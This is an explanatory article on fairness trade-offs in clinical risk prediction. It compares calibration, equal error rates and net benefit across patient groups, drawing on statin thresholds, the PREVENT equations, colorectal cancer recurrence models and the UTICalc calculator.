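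For a flag with equal error rates, Reich and Vijaykumar turn this test into two inequalities. With o_low and o_high for the odds of the outcome in the groups with the lower and higher base rates, they are

(1 − FNR) / FPR ≥ [t / (1 − t)] / o_low

(1 − FPR) / FNR > o_high × (1 − t) / t.

The first inequality concerns the group with the lower base rate, where a flag is less reliable, and the second concerns the group with the higher base rate, where unflagged people are at greater risk. In the example, with a threshold of 40%, both inequalities hold because both left-hand sides equal 4, while the first must be at least 2.67 and the second must be more than 1.5.

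The data must also be good enough to achieve such error rates in both groups, but the standard is not always high. With base rates of 20% and 50% and a threshold of 40%, the data are good enough if the clinic can catch more than 44.4% of cases in each group while flagging 16.7% of the people without the disease. Flagging people at random, with the same false positive rate, would catch 16.7% of cases.

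Extreme thresholds leave much less room for equal error rates. With a 5% threshold in the same groups, unflagged patients in B must have an average risk below 5%. If the clinic leaves half of the healthy patients unflagged, it can miss at most about 2.6% of cases. Flagging everyone also equalizes the error rates, but then the score doesn't help decide whom to treat. Reich and Vijaykumar's definition of "attainable" includes this solution, so anyone relying on their result should check what the flag would do in practice.

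More informative variables make it easier to combine calibration with equal error rates, because they allow more accurate predictions in both groups. Reich and Vijaykumar therefore argue that removing data can make this harder.

### What it costs

Their algorithm starts from the most accurate score available. It chooses the best pair of error rates that both groups can achieve, then changes people's scores as little as possible to produce those rates while keeping calibration. This usually involves some randomisation, so two people with identical records may get different scores. The blood test needed none because it was equally accurate in both groups.

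Reich and Vijaykumar used US survey data to measure the loss of accuracy in predicting whether people would keep up with their rent, mortgage and utility bills. They simulated a lender that approves applicants with at least about a 90% chance of paying, and compared people with and without education beyond secondary school.

| | Most accurate score | Calibrated score with equal approval of reliable payers |
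|---|---|---|
| Reliable payers approved, more educated | 79.5% | 72.7% |
| Reliable payers approved, less educated | 66.1% | 72.7% |
| Unreliable payers approved, more educated | 34.1% | 29.9% |
| Unreliable payers approved, less educated | 25.5% | 33.9% |
| Lender's loss | 0.517 | 0.532 |
| Mean squared error of the score | 0.072 | 0.073 |

The lender's loss rose by about 3%. An existing method that equalised approvals without keeping calibration had the same loss, so the whole increase came from equalising approvals. A score that left out sensitive variables did much worse, with a loss of 0.591 and fewer reliable payers approved in both groups. The increase for the calibrated version looks small, but people with more education who would have paid were refused more often. The experiment equalised only one of the two error rates, and equalising both could raise the loss further.

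Using the Broward County COMPAS data and a threshold of 54%, Reich and Vijaykumar produced new scores that were calibrated by race and had equal false positive and false negative rates. Pleiss and colleagues had found that calibrated COMPAS scores could not meet even one error constraint, but they compared average scores, whereas Reich and Vijaykumar compared errors after applying a threshold. Calibration alone therefore did not make ProPublica's disparity inevitable, but removing it meant changing some defendants' scores, partly at random, and accepting unequal PPV.

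When base rates differ between groups, any algorithm with equal error rates will have unequal PPV unless its flag makes no false positives. In the blood test example, half of the flagged patients in A are healthy, compared with one in five in B. If the flag leads to a biopsy, a flagged patient in A is two and a half times as likely to have an unnecessary one. Showing that equal error rates are possible does not settle whether they are worth this difference.

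In practice, calibration and equal error rates often conflict. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* compared models that read medical images and found that those with smaller fairness gaps between groups tended to have larger calibration gaps. For recognising images with no abnormality, the correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. These figures describe only the models the researchers trained, so they do not establish that a better method would face the same trade-off.

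### Equal PPV also takes extra work

A clinic might prefer to keep PPV equal and let the error rates differ, but calibration does not guarantee equal PPV either. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, point out that if a score is calibrated within groups, a flag based on it will generally have unequal PPV, as in the first clinic example, whereas any flag based on a score with equal error rates at every threshold also has equal error rates.

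They devised a method for finding the most accurate flag that has equal PPV across groups and an equal outcome rate among unflagged people. On US credit scores, the most accurate flag had a PPV of 91% for white people and 79% for Black people. Their method brought both to 91%, and overall accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.8%. The method uses each person's group, and its rule for white people was partly random. Equal PPV can therefore be open to the same objection as equal error rates, that chance decides how some people are treated.

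*From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) shows that a classifier can equalise PPV, its counterpart for unflagged people, FPR and FNR across groups if it can leave some cases undecided and pass them on to a separate process. In a clinic, that process might be a further test or a specialist's opinion. The guarantee covers only the patients who are not passed on, and if one group is referred more often, its members bear more of the delay and expense.

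## Heart-disease risk scores and a fixed treatment threshold

Statins lower cholesterol and reduce the risk of heart attack and stroke. When US doctors consider a statin for a patient with no history of heart disease, they usually estimate the patient's ten-year risk with an equation and compare the result with thresholds in a national guideline. The guideline sets the same thresholds for everyone, so the equation's designers can change the scores but not the level at which doctors act on them.

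### The thresholds and where they come from

In March 2026 the American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* replaced the 2018 cholesterol guideline. Under the old guideline, doctors used the 2013 Pooled Cohort Equations, which have separate equations for Black women, white women, Black men and white men. The new guideline recommends PREVENT (Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events), a 2023 set of equations that does not use race. The new guideline also lowered the treatment thresholds, as Khan and Eaton explain in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* (2026).

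| Risk category | Pooled Cohort Equations, old thresholds | PREVENT, 2026 thresholds | Advice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | below 5% | below 3% | Healthy habits; a statin for some adults aged 30–59 |
| Borderline | 5% to 7.5% | 3% to 5% | Consider a moderate-intensity statin after discussion |
| Intermediate | 7.5% to 20% | 5% to 10% | Start a statin of at least moderate intensity |
| High | 20% or more | 10% or more | Start a high-intensity statin |

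Khan and Eaton advise doctors to consider both the score and factors that the equations omit, such as a family history of early heart disease, and to look for calcium in the coronary arteries if the treatment decision is still uncertain.

The guideline committee based the old 7.5% threshold on randomised trials. Foryciarz explains in *The Meaning of Thresholds* (2021) that the committee compared how many patients doctors must treat for ten years to prevent one heart attack or stroke with how many they must treat to cause one extra case of diabetes, a side effect of statins. At a risk of 7.5%, both moderate- and high-intensity statins prevented more heart attacks and strokes than they caused cases of diabetes. The two effects would have balanced at a risk of about 2.5% for moderate-intensity statins and 6% for high-intensity ones. The committee considered a heart attack or stroke worse than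 diabetes but never quantified the difference, so 7.5% was an expert judgement rather than a calculated value. The committee also assumed that statins reduce risk by the same proportion in every group of patients.

Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026), a pocket edition of the new guideline, gives reasons for the lower thresholds. In trials, the benefits of statins exceeded the harms at ten-year risks of 3% or higher, and PREVENT's estimates are about 40% to 50% lower than those of the older equations.

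### One threshold, different risks

A score of 7.5% corresponds to a real risk of 7.5% only if the score is calibrated. Foryciarz, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating algorithmic fairness in the presence of clinical guidelines*, give the example of a score of 7.5% that corresponds to a real risk of 10% in one group and 6% in another. A doctor who follows the guideline exactly then starts treatment at a real risk of 10% in the first group and 6% in the second. Someone in the first group, where the score understates risk, misses a statin that the guideline would recommend if their real risk is 9%, while someone in the second group, where the score overstates risk, gets one that it would not recommend if their real risk is 6.5%.

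Foryciarz and colleagues call the real risk at the threshold the implied threshold. Their measure of miscalibration, threshold calibration error, is the difference between the threshold t on paper and the implied threshold in group g:

threshold calibration error = t − P(Y = 1 | S = t, G = g).

A negative error means the score understates the group's risk. Calibration within groups makes the error zero in every group at every threshold. A score that satisfies only sufficiency gives every group the same implied threshold, but that threshold may be wrong.

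The Pooled Cohort Equations had this second kind of problem on a large scale, because they overstated risk in general. Murphy, Hershey and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations*, applied both equations to 6,098 participants in a long-running US study, aged 45 to 84 when they enrolled. In each of the four risk categories, the number of people who had a heart attack or stroke was only 50% to 64% of what the older equations predicted. If the same ratio held at the threshold, people with a score of 7.5% had a real risk of about 4% to 5%. Statins may explain part of the shortfall, since many participants started taking them during the study.

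This explains why the 2026 change made less difference than one would expect from a drop in the threshold from 7.5% to 5%. In practice, the old threshold had already been close to 5%. Murphy and colleagues cite an estimate that using PREVENT with the old threshold would have cut the share of adults recommended for a statin by 14.3%. With the new threshold, the share in their data fell only from 55.2% to 50.4%.

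### Recalibration compared with equal error rates

An error that differs between groups is harder to fix because no single change to the threshold corrects it. Foryciarz and colleagues compared two remedies that other researchers had proposed for the Pooled Cohort Equations. One recalibrates the score separately in each group, and the other trains the model to have equal false positive rates (FPR) and equal false negative rates (FNR) across groups.

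The data came from six long-term US studies, including the Framingham offspring study and the Jackson Heart Study. The 25,619 participants were aged 40 to 79, had no history of cardiovascular disease and were not taking statins at the start. Everyone not classified as Black went into a "non-Black" group, because that is how doctors use the equations.

| | People | Mean age | Heart attack, stroke or coronary death within ten years |
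|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 4,426 | 54.6 | 5.7% |
| Black men | 2,931 | 55.1 | 8.2% |
| Non-Black women | 9,693 | 57.4 | 6.0% |
| Non-Black men | 8,569 | 56.9 | 10.4% |

The baseline model was a logistic regression on the usual risk factors (cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking, diabetes and age) plus body mass index, race and sex. Foryciarz and colleagues trained it on 80% of the participants, used 10% for recalibration and kept 10% for testing. To recalibrate, they fitted a curve for each group that converts the model's scores into observed risks. As the other remedy, they retrained the model with a penalty that grew as any group's error rates at the 7.5% and 20% thresholds differed more from the whole population's. They tried four penalty strengths and mainly reported results for the one that worked best.

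The actual risk for each score is the threshold minus the reported calibration error. The spread is the standard deviation across the four groups, in percentage points.

| | No adjustment | Recalibrated by group | Equal-error penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk at a score of 7.5% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| Real risk at a score of 20% | 19.4% | 20.0% | 43.6% |
| Spread between groups at 7.5% | 0.4 | less than 0.4 | 1.1 |
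| Spread between groups at 20% | 1.6 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

As intended, the penalty cut the spread in false positive rates at the 7.5% threshold from 9.4 percentage points to 5.4 while keeping the spread in false negative rates low. But the score no longer estimated risk accurately. Doctors would have considered statins for people whose real risk was 4.2%, and would have told people whose real risk was 40% that they were below the 20% threshold for high-intensity treatment.

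The area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.827 to 0.822 despite this damage. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. It changed little because it depends on the order of the scores, not their values.

At 7.5%, recalibration brought the score closer to the real risk in all four groups, but this also widened the spread in FNR from 2.0 points to 3.8. At 20%, recalibration failed. Among Black men with a score of 20%, the real risk was 16.7% before recalibration and 27.1% after it. The 95% interval for the second figure is 19% to 40%, because the test data included only about 290 Black men, of whom perhaps two dozen had an event. The study therefore provides little evidence about calibration at high risk in the smaller groups. Foryciarz and colleagues suggest that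 the recalibration data were also too sparse at high risk, and that recalibrating by group may not be worthwhile if the original model is already acceptable.

Tests of a 2018 revision of the Pooled Cohort Equations show that a pooled calibration check can miss errors within groups. At a score of 7.5%, the revision's average error was zero, but the real risk varied between groups with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. At a score of 20%, the standard deviation was 5.3 points.

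Foryciarz and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritize calibration around the guideline's thresholds, and that comparing error rates can mislead when treatment starts at a fixed threshold. This is convincing for statins, because a patient gains nothing from an incorrect risk score. But the experiment does not show that equal error rates always require miscalibration. Under the conditions that Reich and Vijaykumar derived, a calibrated score could have equal error rates at the 7.5% threshold in these four groups if, for example, it could flag 75% of cases and 30% of the people who stay well in each group. The scores would then be less accurate for some patients.

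### The cost of fairness penalties in other clinical models

Three of the same researchers had already tested penalties on a much larger scale in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020). They used 25 combinations of a healthcare database, a clinical outcome and a patient characteristic such as race, sex or age. For each combination, they trained a series of models with six types of penalty at increasing strengths. Some penalties discouraged any difference between groups in the distribution of scores. Others compared the groups only among patients who had the outcome, or corresponded to equal error rates by comparing them separately among patients with and without it.

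In nearly every combination, the penalties made predictions within groups worse on several performance measures. An auditor who looked only at the gap between groups could therefore report an improvement while patients got less accurate scores. The penalties also affected calibration differences between groups and how well the models ranked patients from different groups against each other. These side effects varied between combinations, so a developer could not predict them without testing.

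These penalties are stricter than a clinic with one threshold needs, because they push the groups' score distributions, or at least their averages, to match, and not only the error rates at that threshold. A weaker penalty might have smaller drawbacks. Pfohl and colleagues' more basic objection is that the criteria don't account for how a health disparity arose or what treatment will follow the score. They encourage developers to look beyond fairness metrics, for instance at whether the recorded outcome is a biased proxy for the illness.

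### Why error rates depend on the spread of risk

Chouldechova's theorem explains why equal error rates conflict with equal positive predictive value when base rates differ. Error rates also depend on how risk is spread within each group, so they can differ widely between groups with the same base rate, even if the score measures risk perfectly and doctors treat patients with the same risk alike.

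Foryciarz and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of patient, one with a 5% chance of developing a disease and the other with a 50% chance. In the table below, groups C and D contain these patients in different proportions. Group E is an addition to their example, and its higher-risk patients have a 14% risk instead of 50%. Each group has 1,000 patients, the score gives everyone's true risk, and doctors treat patients whose risk is at least 7.5%.

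| | Group C | Group D | Group E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at 5% risk | 900 | 500 | 500 |
| Patients at higher risk | 100 at 50% | 500 at 50% | 500 at 14% |
| Base rate | 9.5% | 27.5% | 9.5% |
| FPR | 5.5% | 34.5% | 47.5% |
| FNR | 47.4% | 9.1% | 26.3% |

Groups C and E have the same base rate, but the false positive rate is almost nine times as high in E, and the false negative rate is nearly twice as high in C. Most people in C are at low risk, and the 5% of them who fall ill make up almost half of the group's cases. Doctors miss these cases because nobody could have told those patients apart from the other 95%. In E, the people above the threshold are only moderately above it, so most of them stay well and count as false positives. No patient in any group would be better off with a different decision, given what the doctors know.

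Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. The threshold determines treatment for patients at the margin, whose risk is close to 7.5%, but the error rates also count patients far from it, whose treatment was never in doubt.

The heart data contain a similar pair of groups. Black and non-Black women had almost the same base rate, 5.7% and 6.0%, but their risks were distributed differently. One of the six studies enrolled older people, whose average age was about 70. It supplied 19% of the non-Black women and, by a rough calculation from the published rates, nearly two thirds of their heart attacks, strokes and coronary deaths. It supplied only 7% of the Black women and about a quarter of their events. In every other study that enrolled both groups, Black women had the higher event rate. A larger share of Black women's events therefore occurred in studies where average risk was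 below the threshold, so even a perfectly calibrated score would probably have missed a larger share of them.

An error-rate gap at a fixed threshold is therefore weak evidence that the score treats a group unfairly, but it can still point to a problem worth fixing. If a group's cases are hard to predict because the model lacks a useful variable, collecting that variable would spread out the group's scores and could reduce both false positives and false negatives.

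### Net benefit

If error rates reflect both the quality of decisions and the spread of risk, an auditor needs a measure that counts the consequences of decisions directly. Net benefit does this by subtracting false positives, weighted by the harm they do, from true positives.

The weight comes from the threshold. A doctor who treats at a risk of t considers treatment and no treatment equally good for a patient at exactly that risk. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise have the outcome, and H the harm of treating someone who would not. At the threshold the expected benefit equals the expected harm:

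t × B = (1 − t) × H, so H / B = t / (1 − t).

With true positives worth 1 each, false positives cost t / (1 − t) each, which is the odds of the threshold. For N patients,

**net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t).**

At 7.5%, the weight is 0.075 / 0.925, or 0.081, so one true positive is worth about twelve false positives. In group C, doctors treat the 100 patients at 50% risk, of whom 50 would fall ill and 50 would not:

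net benefit = 50/1,000 − (50/1,000) × 0.081 = 0.050 − 0.004 = 0.046.

This net benefit is equivalent to finding 46 cases per 1,000 patients with no false positives. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. Treating everybody in C would catch all 95 cases per 1,000 patients but add 905 false positives, for a net benefit of only 0.022.

Subgroup net benefit is net benefit calculated separately for each group. It is 0.046 in C, 0.230 in D and 0.035 in E. Net benefit can never exceed the base rate, so a group with more illness has more to gain from treatment, and D's higher figure does not mean that doctors serve it best. Subgroup net benefit is useful for comparing two policies in the same group.

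Suppose a hospital wanted to lower the FNR in C from 47.4% to the 9.1% found in D. It would have to treat about 727 of C's patients at 5% risk. This would add 36 true positives but also 691 false positives, so net benefit would fall from 0.046 to 0.026 in C, the group the change was meant to help.

The formula also measures the net benefit lost through miscalibration. For every 1,000 people who have a real risk of 9% but scores below 7.5%, a group loses net benefit equivalent to 16 true positives. For every 1,000 who have a real risk of 6.5% but scores above 7.5%, the loss is equivalent to 11 true positives.

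By Murphy and colleagues' counts, 3,073 participants would qualify for a statin under the new rules, of whom 300 had a heart attack or stroke. Under the old rules, 3,364 would qualify, of whom 313 did. At a threshold of 5%, where one true positive is worth 19 false positives, the net benefit is practically the same under the new rules (0.0253) as under the old (0.0250), with 291 fewer people on statins under the new rules.

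The net benefit calculation assumes that a treatment threshold of 7.5% or 5% correctly balances benefit and harm for every group, but the original committee never weighed the two numerically. If statins worked less well or caused more diabetes in one group, that group's threshold should be higher. Net benefit also relies on the recorded outcome, so label bias would distort it just as it distorts calibration.

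### How PREVENT ranks patients from different groups

Many evaluations of risk scores report how well the score ranks patients, but not its calibration at the threshold or its net benefit. They usually measure ranking with the AUC or the related concordance index, calculated separately in each group. The concordance index is the probability that, of two people, the one who has a heart attack or stroke sooner had the higher score.

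Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, object that this compares Black and Asian patients only with others in their own group. A clinic applies the same treatment threshold to all of them, and a score could rank people perfectly within each group but still place one group too low relative to everyone else. The paper's group-level versions of both measures count every pair in which at least one person belongs to the group.

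They tried these measures on PREVENT using electronic health records from 554,675 US adults, 1.8% of whom had a heart attack or stroke during follow-up. The results below come from a test set of 166,088.

| | Concordance, within group | Concordance, group level | AUC, within group | AUC, group level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| Black | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.790 |
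| White | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.789 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.785 |
| Public insurance | 0.683 | 0.630 | 0.676 | 0.825 |

Within groups, PREVENT ranks patients about equally well regardless of race or ethnicity. The group-level measures differ by about 0.07 or 0.08 between Asian patients and Black or white patients, and between Hispanic patients and everyone else. The gap in concordance between publicly and privately insured patients is 0.104 within groups and 0.186 at group level.

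The two group-level measures give conflicting results about which patients are worse off. PREVENT ranks Asian and Hispanic patients better than their comparison groups by concordance, but worse by AUC. For publicly insured patients, concordance is lower at group level than within the group, but AUC is much higher. Wang and colleagues describe the two patterns as related but not identical. They may differ because AUC treats everyone without a recorded event as a non-case, however short their records, while concordance uses a pair only if one person had an event while the other was still under observation. The results establish that within-group measures miss something, but they do not establish which patients PREVENT disadvantages.

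Comparisons across groups also depend on base rates. In the blood test example from the previous section, the calibrated score has a within-group AUC of 0.80 in both A and B (with ties counted as half). Yet a sick patient in A outranks a healthy patient in B only 64% of the time, while a sick patient in B outranks a healthy patient in A 96% of the time. A's patients score lower because their risk is lower. Wang and colleagues warn that their measures do not capture calibration and become very uncertain in small groups.

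A conference abstract from an overlapping team shows how much room for interpretation this leaves. In *Toward a Deeper Understanding of PREVENT for 10 Year Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Risk*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied a cohort of exactly the same size from the same data company. They found a cross-group concordance of 0.849 for white patients and 0.679 for Asian patients, among other disparities, but judged PREVENT fair across subgroups because results were consistent for most subgroups.

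### How well PREVENT is calibrated

When treatment depends on a fixed threshold, a score's calibration matters more than how well it ranks patients, and PREVENT is better calibrated than its predecessor for most people. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (2025) compared the two on 298,276 patients aged 40 to 79. The older equations substantially overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group, whereas PREVENT was close to calibrated in all of them. Murphy and colleagues found that PREVENT was well calibrated in Black participants, with observed events at 94% to 111% of the number predicted across the risk categories. The share of Black participants recommended for a statin fell from 65.2% to 55.1%, the largest drop in any group. PREVENT tended to overestimate risk in Chinese participants, but only 25 of them had an event. The study's participants had contributed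 to the data used to build PREVENT, which probably makes the equations look more accurate than they are.

Younger adults are the clearest exception. In *PREVENT Equations in Young Adults*, Gauen, Petito and colleagues (2026) followed 161,202 members of a Californian health system aged 30 to 39, whom the older equations did not cover. PREVENT predicted only 54% of the cardiovascular disease that Black members developed, compared with 96% to 107% in the other groups. Adding a measure of neighbourhood deprivation did not help. Within-group concordance was similar across groups, at 0.68 to 0.72, so an audit of ranking alone would have missed the underprediction.

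If the same ratio held at the treatment threshold, a Black patient in their thirties with a score of 5% would have a real risk of about 9%, close to the level at which the guideline recommends a high-intensity statin. Few people that age have a ten-year score that high, since only 1.4% of the Black members and 0.6% to 0.7% of the others developed cardiovascular disease during the study. For most people in their thirties, the guideline bases the decision on cholesterol and on PREVENT's estimate of thirty-year risk, which cannot be checked with ten years of data.

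## Taking race out of a risk score

PREVENT may underpredict risk in young Black adults partly because it does not use race. If two groups still differ in risk after a score accounts for its other variables, the score may need to use group membership to be calibrated within each group. Two patients who differ only in group would then get different scores. This conflict between calibration and scoring such patients alike can arise even when the groups have the same base rate, and Chouldechova's theorem does not describe it.

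### Same age, different risk

In an invented example, a clinic knows only each patient's age and group, and it treats anyone with a risk of 5% or more.

| | Group A: patients | Group A: fall ill | Group B: patients | Group B: fall ill | Risk in both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 500 | 20 (4%) | 800 | 48 (6%) | 5.2% |
| Older | 500 | 60 (12%) | 200 | 32 (16%) | 13.1% |
| All | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 8% |

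A score based on age alone puts risk at 5.2% for younger patients and 13.1% for older patients. It overstates risk in group A and understates it in group B at both ages, and the clinic using it treats everyone. A score that also uses the group is calibrated within groups, but the clinic then treats younger patients in B and not those in A. This difference in treatment would be a fault under a test that swapped the group in a patient's record, as Young and Matthews did with gender.

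With X for the other variables, the risk without group membership is

When race (G) is left out of a risk score, the probability of the outcome (Y = 1) for patients with features x is the average of the racial groups' probabilities at x, weighted by each group's share of the patients with those features: P(Y = 1 | X = x) = Σ_g P(G = g | X = x) × P(Y = 1 | X = x, G = g).

Without race, a risk score gives patients who share the same other characteristics an average of their groups' risks, weighted by each group's share of those patients. If the groups' risks differ, the average is too high for some groups and too low for others. It is usually closest to the risk in the largest group, so minorities tend to get the least accurate scores.

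In the example, the only age-based score that is calibrated in both groups gives everyone 8%, which is no help in deciding whom to treat. The conflict would disappear if A and B had the same risk at each age. A score based on age alone would then be calibrated in both groups, even though their base rates would differ because A has more older patients.

In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) found this conflict in survey and laboratory data on about 18,000 US adults. They predicted diabetes from age and body mass index. About 1% of all adults with a score of 1% had diabetes, but about 2% of Asian adults with that score did. Slightly under 1.5% of white adults with a score of 2% had diabetes. Screening is usually worthwhile at a risk above about 1.5%, so a doctor who relied on this score would fail to screen some Asian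 patients who needed it.

Coots and colleagues tried adding family history, waist circumference, income, health insurance and several other variables, but the scores remained miscalibrated. Adding race and ethnicity largely corrected the miscalibration.

### Recurrence of colorectal cancer

Doctors monitor patients for recurrence after colorectal cancer surgery, and a risk score can help them decide how closely. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) studied 4,230 patients of a Southern Californian health system who had surgery for stage I to III cancer between 2008 and 2013.

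The researchers built four models of the risk of recurrence within three years. The first left out race and ethnicity. The second included them and allowed their effect to vary with the stage of the cancer. The third allowed the effect of every variable to differ between groups, and the fourth was a set of separate models, one for each group. The researchers flagged patients whose predicted risk was above 5%, a low threshold chosen because missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test. About three quarters of patients scored above it.

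The table compares the first two models. The last two rows are 100% minus the published negative predictive values.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence within three years | 9.5% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| False negative rate (FNR), without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| FNR, with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False positive rate (FPR), without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
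| FPR, with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |
| Positive predictive value, without race | 13.0% | 20.1% | 16.9% | 16.3% |
| Positive predictive value, with race | 13.3% | 18.1% | 16.3% | 14.4% |
| Recurrence among unflagged patients, without race | 1.2% | 4.4% | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| Recurrence among unflagged patients, with race | 2.4% | 4.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |

The model without race had a calibration slope of 1.00 in the pooled data, meaning that observed risk rose in step with predicted risk. Among Black patients the slope was 1.51, so the scores were too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk ones. Including race lowered this slope to 1.09.

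The slope summarises the whole range of scores and cannot explain why the model missed more recurrences in Black patients than in white patients. Scores that are too high for low-risk patients should, if anything, lead to fewer missed cases. The recurrence rate among unflagged patients is a more direct check of calibration near the threshold, because for a calibrated score it equals those patients' average score, which is below 5%. Without race, this rate was 1.2% for white patients and between 4.0% and 6.4% for the other groups. Low scores almost certainly meant different risks in different groups, so the gap in FNR occurred alongside miscalibration.

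Including race closed the gap in false negative rate (FNR) between Black and white patients. Hispanic patients still had the highest FNR, and 6.1% of the Hispanic patients the model did not flag had a recurrence. With a calibrated score, that figure would be below 5%, though the estimate is uncertain enough that the true rate could be below 5% too.

By contrast, the gap in FPR between the best and worst groups grew from 5.6 percentage points without race to 17.8 points in the model with race, which had the most similar calibration across groups. That model gave higher scores to groups with higher risk, so it also flagged more of their members who stayed well.

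The separate models had the most equal FNRs, ranging from 8.3% to 9.5%, so an auditor who compared only FNRs would have preferred them, but they were less well calibrated. Khor and colleagues report that the separate models had calibration similar to that of the third model, whose slope was 0.83 overall and 0.58 among Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. They suspect that the smaller groups had too few patients to support such flexible models.

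Small numbers also limit the main comparison. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that the first two models each missed about 34 recurrences. About 7 of these were in white patients when the model left out race, and about 17 when it included race. Including race therefore changed whose recurrences were missed without reducing the total.

Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer on several measures. The effect on net benefit, which weighs true positives against false positives, was mixed. On a scale where a perfect model would score 100%, including race lowered net benefit from 72.5% to 70.9% for Black patients and from 62.7% to 60.4% for white patients, but raised it by one to two points in the other two groups. Among Hispanic patients, flagging everyone had a net benefit of 67.5%, higher than that of any of the four models.

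### How many decisions change

A large improvement in calibration can make little difference to treatment. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) compares risk scores with and without race for three diseases. It starts with established equations that use race and removes race by averaging over the groups, as in the formula above.

| | Cardiovascular disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
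|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Statin | Preventive drug | CT screening |
| Threshold | 7.5% | 1.67% | 2% |
| Same decision with and without race | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Net benefit without race, per 10,000 people | 388 | 11 | 158 |
| Extra net benefit from using race, per 10,000 people | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |

Most people's risk is far enough from the treatment threshold that adding race to the score does not move them across it. Those who cross it gain little, because their real risk is usually close to the threshold, where treatment and no treatment are about equally good.

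The diabetes study found the same pattern, although race affected more decisions for some groups. The screening recommendation was the same with or without race and ethnicity in the model for 97% of Black adults, 96% of Hispanic adults, 93% of white adults and 84% of Asian adults. If a screening test costs $100, including race and ethnicity is worth about $1.50 per person on average.

These averages can hide benefits that matter to the people concerned. Adding race to the score increased its net benefit by more than 4% for breast cancer, compared with about 0.5% for cardiovascular disease. Coots and colleagues also assume that the equations with race are accurate, which is doubtful for cardiovascular disease because the Pooled Cohort Equations they used overstated risk. Their figures are better for illustrating a principle than for measuring the effect of removing race from a particular clinic's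 score.

The principle also depends on patients getting treatment whenever it would benefit them. If a shortage limited statins to the quarter of people at highest risk, the treatment threshold would rise to about 12%. People who missed out because of an inaccurate score would then lose much more. For Black patients, using race would increase the net benefit of 533 per 10,000 by about 80, or 15%. Coots and colleagues therefore recommend taking more care in deciding whether to include race when a score is used to ration treatment.

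### UTICalc

Removing race changed many more decisions in UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the risk of urinary tract infection in children aged 2 to 23 months who have a fever. Children this young cannot urinate on demand, so getting a sample quickly requires a catheter, which is uncomfortable. UTICalc recommends a catheter when the estimated risk is at least 2%.

The guidance doctors followed already used race. According to *Disparities in Urine Testing Among Febrile Children in US Emergency Departments*, the American Academy of Pediatrics' 2011 guideline treated white girls and non-Black boys as at higher risk of infection. Critics objected that this implied a physical difference in resistance to infection for which there was no evidence.

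*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes how UTICalc changed. Version 1, from 2018, used the child's age, sex and circumcision status, how high the fever was, whether it had another apparent source, and whether the child was Black. Version 2 kept the same model but alerted doctors when race had decided the recommendation. Version 3, from 2022, replaced race with whether the child had had a previous urinary infection and whether the fever had lasted at least 48 hours.

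Clay Smith, summarising the study behind version 3, reports that the researchers expected 18% more testing of Black children but no increase in the number of infections found. HealthDay's *Role of Race in Calculating UTI Risk in Children Reassessed* (2022) reported that the new variables could replace race without affecting accuracy.

Anderson and colleagues compared versions 1 and 3 on 292 children. Sensitivity, the share of infected children whom the calculator flags (1 minus the FNR), differed between Black and other children by 44 percentage points in version 1 and 14 in version 3. Version 1 gave Black children lower scores, so it presumably missed more of their infections. But the estimates are very imprecise, with standard deviations of 34 and 19 points, because each resample had only 100 children and only the infected ones count towards sensitivity.

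To study the effect on treatment, they modelled the decisions to insert a catheter and give antibiotics.

| Catheter recommendation, version 1 to version 3 | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| No to yes | 27 | 8 |
| Yes to no | 7 | 35 |
| Unchanged | 78 | 137 |

The recommendation changed for 77 of the 292 children, or 26%. Overall use of catheters barely changed, because 20 more Black children and 27 fewer other children would get a catheter. The share of changed decisions is much higher than in the studies by Coots and colleagues, probably because every variable in UTICalc has only two values, so many children have the same score and cross the threshold together. Version 3 also added two variables, so removing race was not the only change.

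Anderson and colleagues then calculated expected utility, the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probability. It was 0.950 for both versions, on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that removing race improved fairness in predictions but not in patient outcomes.

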